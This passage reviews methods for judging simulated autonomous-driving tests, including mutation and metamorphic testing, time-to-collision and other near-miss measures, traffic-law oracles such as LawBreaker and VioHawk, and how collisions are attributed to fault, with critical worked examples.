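*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes a version of mutation testing for modular systems such as Apollo. The tester alters the messages that modules send each other instead of damaging one module. For example, the tester could delete the vehicle in front from the perception module's list of obstacles for one second, add a phantom obstacle, or shift an obstacle's position. The tester would use a hazard analysis to choose the faults, so that each one corresponds to a realistic danger.

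Shin distinguishes two results:

- A mutant is *weakly killed* if the altered message changes the steering, throttle or other control commands but makes no difference to safety.
- It is *strongly killed* if the change makes the car break a safety requirement that the original system met.

If the mutant doesn't change the control commands in any test, the tester treats it as equivalent. If it changes them in some test but never causes a safety violation, the test set is inadequate, and the tester looks for a scenario in which the fault does cause harm. For example, missing a vehicle for one second might only change the throttle slightly on an otherwise empty stretch of road, but it could cause a crash if that vehicle is close ahead.

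The proposal is meant to judge whether a set of tests is thorough enough, and it takes the safety requirements as given. If the only requirement were to stay in the lane, a fault that deleted a message and made the car run over a pedestrian would be at most weakly killed, as long as the car stayed in its lane. Testers could still use the same faults to evaluate an oracle, by introducing one with obviously dangerous results and checking whether the oracle fails the run.

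Shin presents no experiments and identifies several obstacles. Simulators can produce slightly different runs from the same settings, so a change in the steering may have nothing to do with the fault. It is also unknown whether tests that detect simple message faults would detect the more complicated ones that occur in real systems.

### Dangerous driving inside the lane

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, give two examples of runs that pass the OOB rule but look dangerous. In BeamNG.tech, a car stays in its lane at 50 km/h while ignoring a speed bump and heading towards solid roadside posts. In CARLA, a car drives through a red light without leaving its lane. A stricter threshold would not flag either run, because no part of the car is outside the lane.

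The simulated bumps had sharp edges that could damage a car even at a reasonable speed, so that test was partly unfair. Birchler and colleagues also could not tell whether the traffic light had turned red just after the car's software last checked it. But the general objection does not depend on these details, since the OOB rule takes no account of speed, obstacles or signals.

A lane-departure test also misses a car that stops for no reason. Panichella and colleagues listed stopping in the middle of the road among the problems the 2021 contest was meant to expose. A car that is stationary in its lane has an OOB share of zero, so a tester needs a separate check that the car reaches its goal.

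The rule can also count good driving as a failure. If a child runs into the road and the car swerves briefly across an empty opposite lane to avoid them, the car fails under the OOB rule, which would pass a car that stayed in its lane and hit the child.

How serious these objections are depends on the system under test. DAVE-2 controls only steering, so it makes little sense to count running a red light as a failure. On the contests' empty roads, leaving the lane is also the main thing that can go wrong. A complete driving system must handle traffic, signals and obstacles, so it needs more checks. *scenoRITA* criticises earlier studies for mostly relying on a single oracle, either for collisions or for lane-keeping, and uses five oracles, based on criteria from Apollo's developers.

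The choice of oracle can also affect which system looks best. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) propose a language for writing oracles independently of the simulator and the driving system. They used it to implement three types of existing oracle, and they report in their ICSE 2020 summary that the same driving systems could rank very differently depending on the oracle.

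### How safe the runs feel to people

Birchler and colleagues also tested whether OOB verdicts match people's sense of safety. They showed simulated drives in BeamNG.tech and CARLA to 50 participants, first on an ordinary screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each set-up, participants watched a warm-up drive, then one drive without obstacles and one with obstacles. They rated the last two from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). At the end of the CARLA session, they could control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered.

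Participants rated passing runs as safer than failing ones, so the out-of-bounds (OOB) rule captures something people care about. Obstacles made failing runs feel much less safe (p = 3.52 × 10⁻¹⁶) but made no statistically significant difference to passing runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if obstacles had no effect. It probably overstates the evidence here, because the test treats ratings as independent, although each participant gave many.

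Obstacles may have mattered so much in failing runs because participants disliked the collisions rather than the mere presence of obstacles. One participant commented on a car that left the road in a bend, hit obstacles without slowing down and got flat tyres. Another was fairly content with a car that went off the road at the end, because it didn't bump into anything. Both runs count as failures under the OOB rule, although the first did far more damage.

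The headset made no significant difference to how safe the runs felt (p = 0.16), and the paper is inconsistent about whether they felt slightly safer or slightly less safe with it. Researchers may therefore be able to collect ratings from ordinary videos, though a study of 50 people could miss a small effect.

Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013). Birchler and colleagues suggest that people may distrust the software and feel reassured by having some control. But participants could also slow down before a hazard, which may have made the drive actually safer. The drives with speed control always came after the others, so familiarity with the simulator may also have contributed.

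If control makes people feel safer without reducing the danger, that is a reason to be cautious about using their ratings as an oracle. A passenger may feel safe in a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian if the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The same passenger may feel unsafe when the car passes close to a wall, even if it is fully under control. Ratings can help identify driving that passengers would not accept and factors that a rule has left out, such as obstacles and speed, but they cannot establish how likely a crash is.

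The participants came mainly from academic computer science, so other passengers might react differently. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17% more realistic than older participants did. The organisers of the 2025 contest, who included two of the study's researchers, cited the study when they announced plans to add other measures, obstacles and weather to later editions.

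## Judging by consistency between related runs

The lane rule and the quality thresholds judge each run on its own. A tester can also run the system twice, under conditions that differ in a known way, and check whether its behaviour changed as it should. This is *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed for ordinary software in 1998.

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x. If the program returns 0.96 for 1.3 and −0.91 for −1.3, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing either correct value. The rule that connects the two inputs and their outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. The original test is the *source* test and the altered one is the *follow-up*.

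The tester can't tell from a violation which answer is wrong, and finding no violation is only weak evidence that the program is correct. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation.

In driving, a typical relation is that the same road should need nearly the same steering angle in light fog as in clear weather. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) also uses a relation much like the one for sines. Flipping the camera image from left to right should make the network steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. This works for lane-keeping with a camera in the middle of the car, but not for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side.

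### DeepTest and its tolerance

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the method to driving networks in *DeepTest*. They altered recorded road images in nine ways, including changes of brightness, rotation, blur, fog and rain, and tested three networks from a competition run by Udacity. They didn't require identical angles, because a car can usually steer safely at slightly different ones. Their rule was

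(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses the tolerance λ. The angles run from −1 to 1, and 1 stands for 25 degrees.

Despite its name, this relation compares the network's two outputs with the human's angle, not with each other. It therefore needs labelled images and treats the human's angle as the correct one.

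One of the networks, Rambo, had an MSE of 0.05. If λ is 5, the squared difference may be up to 0.25, so the network may be off by 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. Now take two invented cases:

- On a bend, the human steers 10 degrees and the network, given the foggy image, steers 16. Differences of this size can be a matter of driving style. Six degrees is 0.24 on the scale, and its square is about 0.058.
- On a straight road, the human steers 0 degrees and the network steers 10. That is 0.4 on the scale, and its square is 0.16. At 25 km/h, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles would be about 1.5 metres off course after one second.

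| λ | Largest difference allowed | Harmless 6-degree difference | Dangerous 10-degree difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6° | Fails (false alarm) | Fails |
| 2 | 7.9° | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 9.7° | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 12.5° | Passes | Passes (missed failure) |

A λ of 2 or 3 gets both cases right, but in practice the tester would not know in advance which differences were harmless. The same λ also allows more error on altered images for networks that steer worse on ordinary ones. Epoch, another of the three, had an MSE of 0.10, so a λ of 5 allows it to be off by almost 18 degrees.

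The choice of λ largely determines how many errors DeepTest reports. For rain, it reported 6,133 at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. At λ = 5, it reported 6,339 errors across all alterations. Tian and colleagues inspected these by hand and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. They inspected only images that had broken the rule, so the number of dangerous outputs the rule missed is unknown. The networks also never drove, so the study didn't test whether any of these errors would take a car off the road.

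For simple alterations such as rotation, the researchers left out any that raised the network's average error too much, because a heavily rotated image may call for different steering. But this filter would also discard a fair alteration that the network handles badly in general. If a network steered poorly on all dark images, for example, the filter could exclude darkened images from the test.

### DeepRoad and what replaced it

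According to DeepRoad, DeepTest's fog looked like smoke laid over a dimmed photograph and its rain like a set of drawn lines. DeepRoad instead trained a generative adversarial network, an earlier kind of image generator than diffusion models, on YouTube footage of heavy snow and rain. It also dropped the human label and reports an inconsistency if the driving network's steering angles for the original and altered images differ by more than a fixed number of degrees.

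The count again depended on the limit. For Chauffeur in snow, it fell from 4,839 inconsistencies at 10 degrees to 653 at 40. But for Autumn in rain, it was 5,279 at every limit from 10 to 40 degrees, so the steering angle changed by more than 40 degrees in all of those images. Tian and colleagues give the maximum steering angle in Udacity's data as 25 degrees each way, so a change that large would be almost from full left to full right.

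The developers suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier images. Another possible explanation is that the test caused much of the inconsistency. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement between successive images. If the generator altered each image separately, the painted rain could have changed abruptly from one image to the next and looked like movement.

Diffusion models have since replaced both tools' methods of altering images, and closed-loop simulators let researchers apply relations to complete drives.

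### Relations over whole simulated runs

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested InterFuser in CARLA using 13 relations from earlier studies. Some require the car to slow by at least 20%, for instance at night, in rain or when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Others require its steering to change by no more than one degree under changes such as thicker fog.

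CoCoMEGA keeps two populations, one of source scenarios and one of changes to them. It pairs scenarios with changes, simulates each scenario with and without the change, and measures how badly the car broke the expected relation between the two runs. For example, if the car drove at 8 metres per second in dry weather, it should drive at no more than 6.4 in rain. If it drives at 7, the violation is 0.6. A scenario's fitness is the largest violation it produced with any change, and a change's fitness is the largest it produced in any scenario. A change that causes a large violation in one scenario can therefore be kept and tried in others.

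*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often use metamorphic relations only to check behaviour, and rarely to decide what to test next.

Comparing two drives is harder than comparing two steering angles. A car that slows down in the rain reaches each junction later, so after 20 seconds it is on a different part of the road than in the other run. CoCoMEGA first matches moments in the two speed records by stretching or compressing time a little. It chooses the matching with the smallest overall difference in speed, which may make a car appear to have slowed less than it did. It then counts only the moments when the relation should apply, such as when a pedestrian is close.

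With a budget of 200 simulations, CoCoMEGA found on average 87% more distinct violations than random search and 83% more than an ordinary genetic algorithm. The absolute numbers were small. At one intermediate setting for severity and distinctness, it found 3.8 violations per session, compared with 2.1 and 1.8 for the other two methods. None of the three methods found a case in which fog or rain changed InterFuser's steering enough to count as a violation. The researchers suggest that InterFuser copes well with weather, and its lidar may have helped.

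Three safety experts then rated the 50 most severe violations. Their average agreement that a case involved a safety risk was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is evidence that the worst violations involve safety risks, but it is weak evidence about the milder ones. The experts also saw no passing runs for comparison, and the researchers had marked where each violation occurred.

Some of the relations are questionable because good driving could violate them. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle gets bigger, but a car may need to swing wider around a lorry than around a motorcycle. Another requires unchanged steering when more road users appear, even though one of them might be standing in the car's path.

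### Relations taken from traffic rules

Writing relations by hand is slow, and a small fixed set covers few situations. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules.

1. Several language models turn each rule into a relation with three parts: a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. A rule about stopping at red lights becomes "at an intersection, if a red light is added, the car should slow down".
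2. One of these models then checks the versions against the rule, and the system keeps the best one.
3. A model that can interpret images describes a recorded driving scene, and the system picks a relation that fits it.
4. Image generators add the object or change the weather, then produce a short video.
5. A driving network predicts speed and steering for both versions, and the system checks whether they changed as the relation requires.

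Three specialists in metamorphic testing approved more than 93% of the relations, but some hold only in certain circumstances. For example, a new 50 km/h sign should not slow a car already doing 40, and a green light should not make a stationary car "keep its current speed". Liang and colleagues therefore choose only source scenes in which the relation makes sense. Image editing was a bigger obstacle, as only 41% of the German follow-ups and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks, mostly because the requested change did not show up properly in the picture.

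The researchers then asked 15 licensed drivers to judge whether the network's predicted motion was reasonable in 118 valid pairs of scenes. The table gives each outcome as a share of all cases.

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% (false positives) |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% (false negatives) | 36.9% |

The relations' verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2% of cases, but two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would match in about 50%. The error figures also look milder than they are because each is a share of all cases. The relations missed 39% of the cases in which drivers saw a violation and raised false alarms in 29% of those in which drivers saw none.

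The drivers are not a firm standard either, since their agreement with one another was only 0.25 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one disputed case, a network kept its speed after the editor added snow. The relation required it to slow down, but drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. Liang and colleagues counted this as a false positive, though they maintained that a car should in principle slow down in snow. In another case, a network satisfied the relation by slowing for a red light, but drivers expected a full stop.

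AutoMT works on recorded images, so the predicted speeds never moved a car. The researchers plan to extend it to simulation.

### Inconsistency, error and danger

A tester has to choose the right behaviour to compare between runs. At moderate speed, a snowy bend needs much the same steering as a dry one, so in their digital-twin framework Zhang and colleagues can reasonably expect a steering network's output to stay almost the same. A complete driving system also controls its speed, and a careful driver slows down in snow. A relation that required the same speed in both conditions would fail a car that slowed down and pass one that continued at 70 km/h.

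Requiring the car to slow by a fixed percentage only partly solves the problem, because the danger depends on the car's speed rather than on how much it slowed. By the speed formula used earlier, a bend with a 50-metre radius allows about 71 km/h on dry asphalt and 40 km/h on packed snow. If the relation requires a 20% reduction, a car that slows from 71 to 57 km/h satisfies it but slides off the road. A car that takes the bend at 30 km/h in both conditions is safe, yet it violates the relation.

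A system that makes the same mistake in both runs also passes. If it fails to detect a pedestrian in clear weather and again in fog, its steering and speed may be the same in both runs. As Ayerdi and colleagues point out, satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. To catch such mistakes, the tester needs an oracle that judges each run on its own, such as a check for collisions.

Inconsistency, error and danger can therefore occur in different combinations:

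| In clear weather | In fog | Inconsistent? | Error? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers 2 degrees | Steers 5 degrees for one frame, then recovers | Yes, if the tolerance is 2 degrees | No | No |
| Brakes for a pedestrian | Does not brake | Yes | Yes, in fog | Yes |
| Does not brake for a pedestrian | Does not brake | No | Yes, in both | Yes |
| Stops for no reason on an empty road | Drives on normally | Yes | Yes, in clear weather | Probably not |

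Zhang and colleagues tested whether inconsistency coincides with crashes. They altered images from recordings of a DAVE-2 network in Udacity's simulator and looked for large changes in the network's output. The snow relation raised an alarm in 141 of 196 crash cases (72%) and in 72 of 480 cases without a crash (15%). Inconsistency was a useful warning, but it was absent in more than a quarter of the crash cases.

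The paper also claims much better precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) than older methods, with 66% for the snow relation. That comparison isn't fair, because the older methods were tested on thousands of crash-free cases instead of 480 and so had far more opportunities for false alarms. One of them, which measures how unfamiliar an image is, had a precision of 37% with 2,848 crash-free cases. The snow relation had a 15% false alarm rate, so on that many cases it would have raised about 427 false alarms, and its precision would have been about 25%. It would still have detected more of the crashes, 72% against the older method's 55%.

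### Comparing different systems

*Differential testing* gives several systems the same input and compares their outputs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, searched for images on which similar networks disagreed, reasoning that if one car turns left and the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. The method needs no labels, but systems that disagree may both be right, as when they pass an obstacle on different sides, and networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. A newer tool, CoCoMagic, combines differential and metamorphic testing to compare versions of one driving system. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, used it to search for scenarios in which one version of InterFuser broke a metamorphic relation much more severely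 than another. Developers can use this to detect that an update has changed how the car drives, but the comparison shows no difference if both versions break the relation equally badly.

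## Near misses and broken traffic rules

A run can end without a collision because the car drove carefully, or because a pedestrian happened to step back in time. An oracle that detects only collisions passes both runs. To tell them apart, testers measure how close the car came to a collision, or check whether it broke a traffic rule.

### Measuring a near miss

Suppose the ego vehicle is 12 metres behind another car and closing the gap at 8 metres per second. Three common measures describe this situation:

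- *Time to collision* (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, or 12/8 = 1.5 seconds. The cars will touch after that time if neither changes speed.
- *Minimum distance* is the smallest gap during the whole run. If the ego vehicle brakes late and gets within 2 metres before the speeds match, the minimum distance is 2 metres.
- *Required deceleration* is the steady braking that would just prevent contact. If the car in front keeps its speed, this is v²/(2d) = 8²/(2 × 12), or 2.7 m/s², where v is the closing speed and d is the gap.

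Time to collision (TTC) is the most widely used measure of a near miss. Hayward introduced it in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). TTC does not account for how well the car can brake. For example, it can be 1.5 seconds in two situations that differ only in the road surface. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tyres can slow the car at up to 7.8 m/s², and the car needs only about a third of that to avoid a crash. On packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.25, the car can slow at only 2.5 m/s², which is not enough to prevent the crash by braking alone.

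TTC alone also doesn't show how hard a car must brake. For a given TTC, the required deceleration is v/(2 × TTC), so it rises in proportion to the closing speed v.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queue | 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.7 m/s² |
| Example above | 12 m | 8 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| End of a motorway jam | 30 m | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² |
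| Two cars passing in opposite directions | 0.5 m, side to side | 0 m/s sideways | Infinite | 0 m/s² |

In the last row, only the minimum distance shows any danger, because the cars are on parallel paths that never meet and so TTC and required deceleration show none. At 50 km/h, a heading error of two degrees would close the half-metre gap in about a second.

Junctions cause a similar problem. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) explains that TTC is infinite unless the prediction puts both road users in the same place at the same moment, which is unlikely when their paths cross. An alternative is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. If a pedestrian steps out of the car's path 0.3 seconds before the car gets there, the post-encroachment time is 0.3 seconds,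 even if the TTC was infinite throughout. It can be calculated only after the event, but an oracle that works from a log can still use it.

### From a measure to a verdict

As with roads, a search needs a fitness value that varies between runs even when they all pass, and TTC doesn't always provide one. If TTC is infinite in all 20 variants of a junction scenario, for example, the search can't use it to rank them. The smallest distance between the two predicted paths would be a better guide, because it is finite even when the paths don't meet.

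The tester has to add a threshold to decide whether a run passes or fails. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a different one for each type of scenario. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the car fails if it comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian while still moving. A car that has stopped should not fail because the pedestrian walks close past it. When another car cuts in, the run fails if the time to collision (TTC) drops below 0.5 seconds.

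That threshold is strict in slow traffic and very lenient in fast traffic, because the deceleration required at the threshold, in m/s², equals the closing speed in m/s. A car closing at 2 m/s fails even though gentle braking at 2 m/s² would be enough. A car closing at 20 m/s with a TTC of 0.6 seconds passes unless it crashes, even though it would need to brake at almost 17 m/s², more than twice what its tyres allow. A limit on required deceleration, set as a share of what the car can achieve, would avoid this problem but would still miss the two cars passing side by side.

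*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes observed violations, such as collisions, from risks inferred from measures such as time to collision (TTC). TTC is calculated on the assumption that neither car will change speed, so a driver who brakes late but firmly may have the situation under control even when TTC is low. Anyone who bases an oracle on such a measure therefore needs to justify the threshold.

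### A red-light rule as a formula

Traffic law defines many failures that involve no contact. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) turns Chinese traffic laws into oracles by writing them in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", which can apply to a limited period.

Article 38 prohibits vehicles from passing a red light unless they are turning right. LawBreaker's version for vehicles that are not turning right is, in words:

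always (if the light is red, and the stop line or junction is within 2 metres, and the car is not turning right, then within 3 time steps its speed falls below 0.5 km/h).

To evaluate this, a program goes through the log and finds every moment at which all three conditions hold. For each one, it takes the car's lowest speed from then until three time steps later and subtracts 0.5. The largest result is the score for the run, and a score of 0 or more means that the car broke the rule. Here are three invented runs in which the conditions hold only at the first step:

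| Run | Speed at each step (km/h) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 12, 7, 3, 0 | −0.5 | Lawful |
| Slows but rolls through | 12, 8, 5, 4 | 3.5 | Broken |
| Drives straight through | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 39.5 | Broken |

The score distinguishes rolling through from driving straight through, but it gives little information about how close a lawful car came to breaking the rule. Speed can't fall below zero, so every car that stops scores −0.5, whether it braked early or at the last moment. This kind of score works better for a speed limit. With a limit of 80 km/h, a top speed of 85 scores 5 and one of 70 scores −10, so the score rises as the search gets closer to a violation.

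The formula also contains numbers that the law does not. If a time step lasts one second, the car in the first row travels about 4.4 metres while stopping, ends up more than 2 metres past the line, and still counts as lawful. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car that brakes gently to a halt exactly at the line counts as breaking the rule, because it needs about 1.4 seconds to cover the last 2 metres and the formula allows only 0.3 seconds. Users can change these numbers, but someone has to choose them, as with a TTC threshold.

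Other parts of the translation make permitted actions mandatory. Under the article, vehicles turning right "can pass" on red if they don't hinder anyone. LawBreaker's formula requires a car in this position to start moving within two time steps, so a car that waits for green counts as breaking the law.

### What LawBreaker and VioHawk found

LawBreaker lists the ways to break each law and searches for a scenario that produces each one. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo on 24 laws and found violations of 14. An accident also occurred in 173 of the test cases. The researchers attribute these accidents to the violations, but they checked only that both occurred in the same run. The search found only slightly more violations than random testing. It found on average between 16 and 25 of 82 possible violations per run, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo, compared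 with between 15 and 24 for random testing.

These results are not evidence about Apollo's vision, because the researchers gave it the true positions of obstacles instead of making it detect them.

*VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) represents traffic laws as areas on the map. While the light is red, for example, the area beyond the stop line is hazardous, and driving into it is a violation. At each moment, VioHawk calculates the area the car could reach next and how much of it is hazardous. It then places or moves other vehicles to block the lawful routes, so that the remaining ways forward lead into the hazardous area. This guides the search better than a score such as "60 km/h in an 80 zone", which shows how close the car is to a violation but not which vehicle to move.

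VioHawk's developers built a set of 42 scenarios in which Apollo 7.0 breaks a Chinese or US traffic law, then gave each tool three hours per starting scenario to reproduce the violations. VioHawk reproduced 40, and none of the six other tools reproduced more than 13. Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison tools, since AV-Fuzzer looks only for collisions and DriveFuzz uses a general driving-quality score to guide its search. In tests of ten other laws, VioHawk found nine previously unknown violations in Apollo 7.0 and eight in Apollo 8.0.

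In one violation, Apollo overtook across a double yellow line. Its code checked for single solid lines before changing lanes, but not for double ones. An oracle based on TTC or collisions would have found this bug only if the generator had also put an oncoming car in the right place.

### Deriving rules from legal text

Writing traffic laws as logical formulas by hand is slow, and the laws differ between countries and change over time. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to translate the German road code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic.

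Before a program can apply a traffic rule, it has to identify the situations the rule covers. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) concentrate on this step. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions, drew up 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection", and trained a language model to match provisions to tags. For a given traffic scene, the system retrieves the matching provisions and writes out what the car must and must not do.

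| Method | Share of correct tags found | Share of assigned tags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without training | 96% | 19% |
| Trained system | 95% | 76% |

The untrained model tended to connect things that often occur together, so it tagged rules that only mention traffic lights as rules about intersections. Such mistakes would cause false alarms in an oracle, because it would hold the car to rules that don't apply. About a quarter of the tags the trained system assigns are still wrong.

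Its output is also text rather than a formula, so someone still has to turn "slow down in the work zone" into a speed and a distance. Jian and colleagues scored the requirements by how closely their wording and meaning matched human-written reference answers. That is a weak test for legal text, since a sentence missing a "not" shares most of its words with the correct one.

### Whether a broken rule is a safety failure

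Sun and colleagues argue that running a red light is unacceptable even if the car never hits anything. Other road users rely on the rules, and a car that runs a red light at an empty junction may have avoided a crash only by luck. Some violations also do harm that no measure of distance would detect. For example, Jian and colleagues mention a driverless Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and hindered emergency crews.

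The argument against counting every broken traffic law as a failure is that laws also serve purposes other than safety, and good drivers sometimes break them. Sun and colleagues themselves separate dangerous violations from inefficient ones, such as staying put at a green light. If a van has stopped in a lane bordered by a solid line and the road ahead is clear, the ego vehicle may cross the line to get past. It then fails under a formula that prohibits crossing solid lines. If it waits behind the van instead, it may fail a different oracle, such as DriveFuzz's rule against standing still for 60 seconds without good reason.

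The law may already include an exception for such cases. Britain's Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A tester can add this exception to the formula but has to decide what "clear" means. If passing the van takes 6 seconds at 20 km/h and an oncoming car is doing 50 km/h, the two vehicles together cover about 117 metres, so requiring 100 metres of clear road would not be enough.

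A run can also be lawful and still frighten somebody. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 50 km/h with 60 centimetres to spare, in a country whose law sets no minimum passing distance. The car breaks no rule, its time to collision (TTC) is infinite and its required deceleration is zero, but if the cyclist swerved around a pothole the car would hit them. Westhofen and colleagues describe the *space occupancy index*, which would register this pass. It gives each cyclist or pedestrian a personal space, whose size the tester must also choose, and counts how often other road users intrude on it.

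A broken rule is therefore good evidence of a fault in the software but much weaker evidence of danger. It makes sense to report the two separately, for example as "crossed a solid line, nearest oncoming car 200 metres away". *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines them instead. A language model rates each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs, and the violation's weight is severity × occurrence / 4. ROMAN found violations of all 81 clauses it tested on Apollo, and its weights steer the search away from trivial ones. But a rare, deadly violation (severity 4, occurrence 1) gets the same weight as a common, minor one (severity 1, occurrence 4).

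### Predicting failures before they happen

Some tools try to predict a failure before it happens. SelfOracle, published in 2020, uses a network trained to reconstruct camera images from normal driving, and raises an alarm when the network reconstructs a new image badly. The automated validity checks for generated images use the same kind of network. A later tool, ThirdEye, uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. Neither method needs to know where other road users are, so in principle both could run in a real car. But a dangerous scene can still look familiar, such as when a car cuts in on an ordinary street.

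Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, use prediction to decide what to test next. Their tool, Foresee, starts with a run in which nothing went wrong:

1. It finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and pedestrians who came within 50.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's. If they did not, it varies the ego vehicle's speed and turning slightly to see whether the paths would then come within 2 metres of each other.
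3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out a few seconds around each of the top ones.
4. It creates four variants of each clip by replacing the nearest road user with a different model or changing its steering, and simulates them.

Yang and colleagues' SimADFuzz also predicts violations but uses the predictions to choose between whole scenarios, whereas Foresee reuses the most promising seconds of a run that a fuzzer would normally discard.

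The researchers tested InterFuser and TransFuser, another system that combines cameras and lidar. In its best configuration, Foresee caused 122 collisions in 1,811 simulations. Clips chosen by SelfOracle led to 88 collisions and randomly chosen clips to 53. Most of Foresee's advantage came from the tests with InterFuser. With TransFuser, the totals were 28 for Foresee, 23 for SelfOracle and 21 for random choice, and the difference between Foresee and random choice was very small.

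Foresee also missed many collisions. It found 94 in InterFuser's runs, while the researchers found 233 by testing a clip around every second of those runs. That exhaustive search took more than 66 hours, compared with about 6 for Foresee. Foresee also found failures on routes where DriveFuzz had found none, adding 31 to DriveFuzz's 33 for InterFuser and 17 to DriveFuzz's 37 for TransFuser.

Naziri and Stocco then trained classifiers to predict from the minimum TTC, distance and relative speed which encounters would end in a collision after a small change. In four of the five types of scenario, the classifiers found between 64% and 86% of these encounters, but at most 41% of their alarms were correct. In one type, encounters with a TTC of more than 30 seconds led to collisions after such a change. TTC therefore doesn't reliably show whether a run was safe or close to failure.

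The collisions also depend on how much Foresee changes the steering. The paper describes these changes as slight, but Foresee draws each new steering value at random from the full range that the simulator accepts. About 90 of the 122 collisions were side impacts with other vehicles, and in some of these the other vehicle may have swerved into the car.

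## Collisions: which were avoidable and who was at fault

A generator that controls the other cars can always cause a crash. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and an oncoming car swerves into its lane 5 metres ahead, no braking or steering can prevent a collision, so the crash is not evidence of a defect in the driving software.

Few researchers would dispute this much. They disagree about which collisions to discard: only those that no driver could have prevented, or also those that another road user caused. Zhong and colleagues keep the two ideas apart. In their survey, a scenario is *avoidable* if a proper reaction by the ego vehicle would have prevented the danger, and *responsible* if the ego vehicle was at least partly to blame. All four combinations can occur:

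| | Ego vehicle at fault | Someone else at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | It pulls out in front of a car in plain view | A car runs a stop sign 60 metres ahead, and the ego vehicle does not brake |
| Unavoidable in the last seconds | It takes a blind bend too fast and meets a stationary lorry | A car runs into it while it waits at a red light |

Some generators do not assess who was at fault. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a method that counted every collision as a success, although the pedestrian was responsible for some of them. Another method produced only rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle, so there was no need to assess fault.

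In their 2025 critique of testing methods, Li and colleagues collected figures on how many generated collisions were not the ego vehicle's fault:

| Source of the scenarios | Collisions | Not attributed to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars with random starting points and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starting points in the CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

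Different teams made these counts, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The counts also show only who was at fault, and some of the 151 AV-Fuzzer collisions that other cars caused may still have been avoidable.

### Tests that always leave a safe response

One solution is to generate only situations that the ego vehicle can handle. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) does this for four manoeuvres: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights. In all but the traffic-light scenario, another car approaches on the road or lane that the ego vehicle is about to enter or cross. A further vehicle may be stopped on the road beyond. The ego vehicle must decide whether to wait or go.

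Three functions describe what the car can do:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
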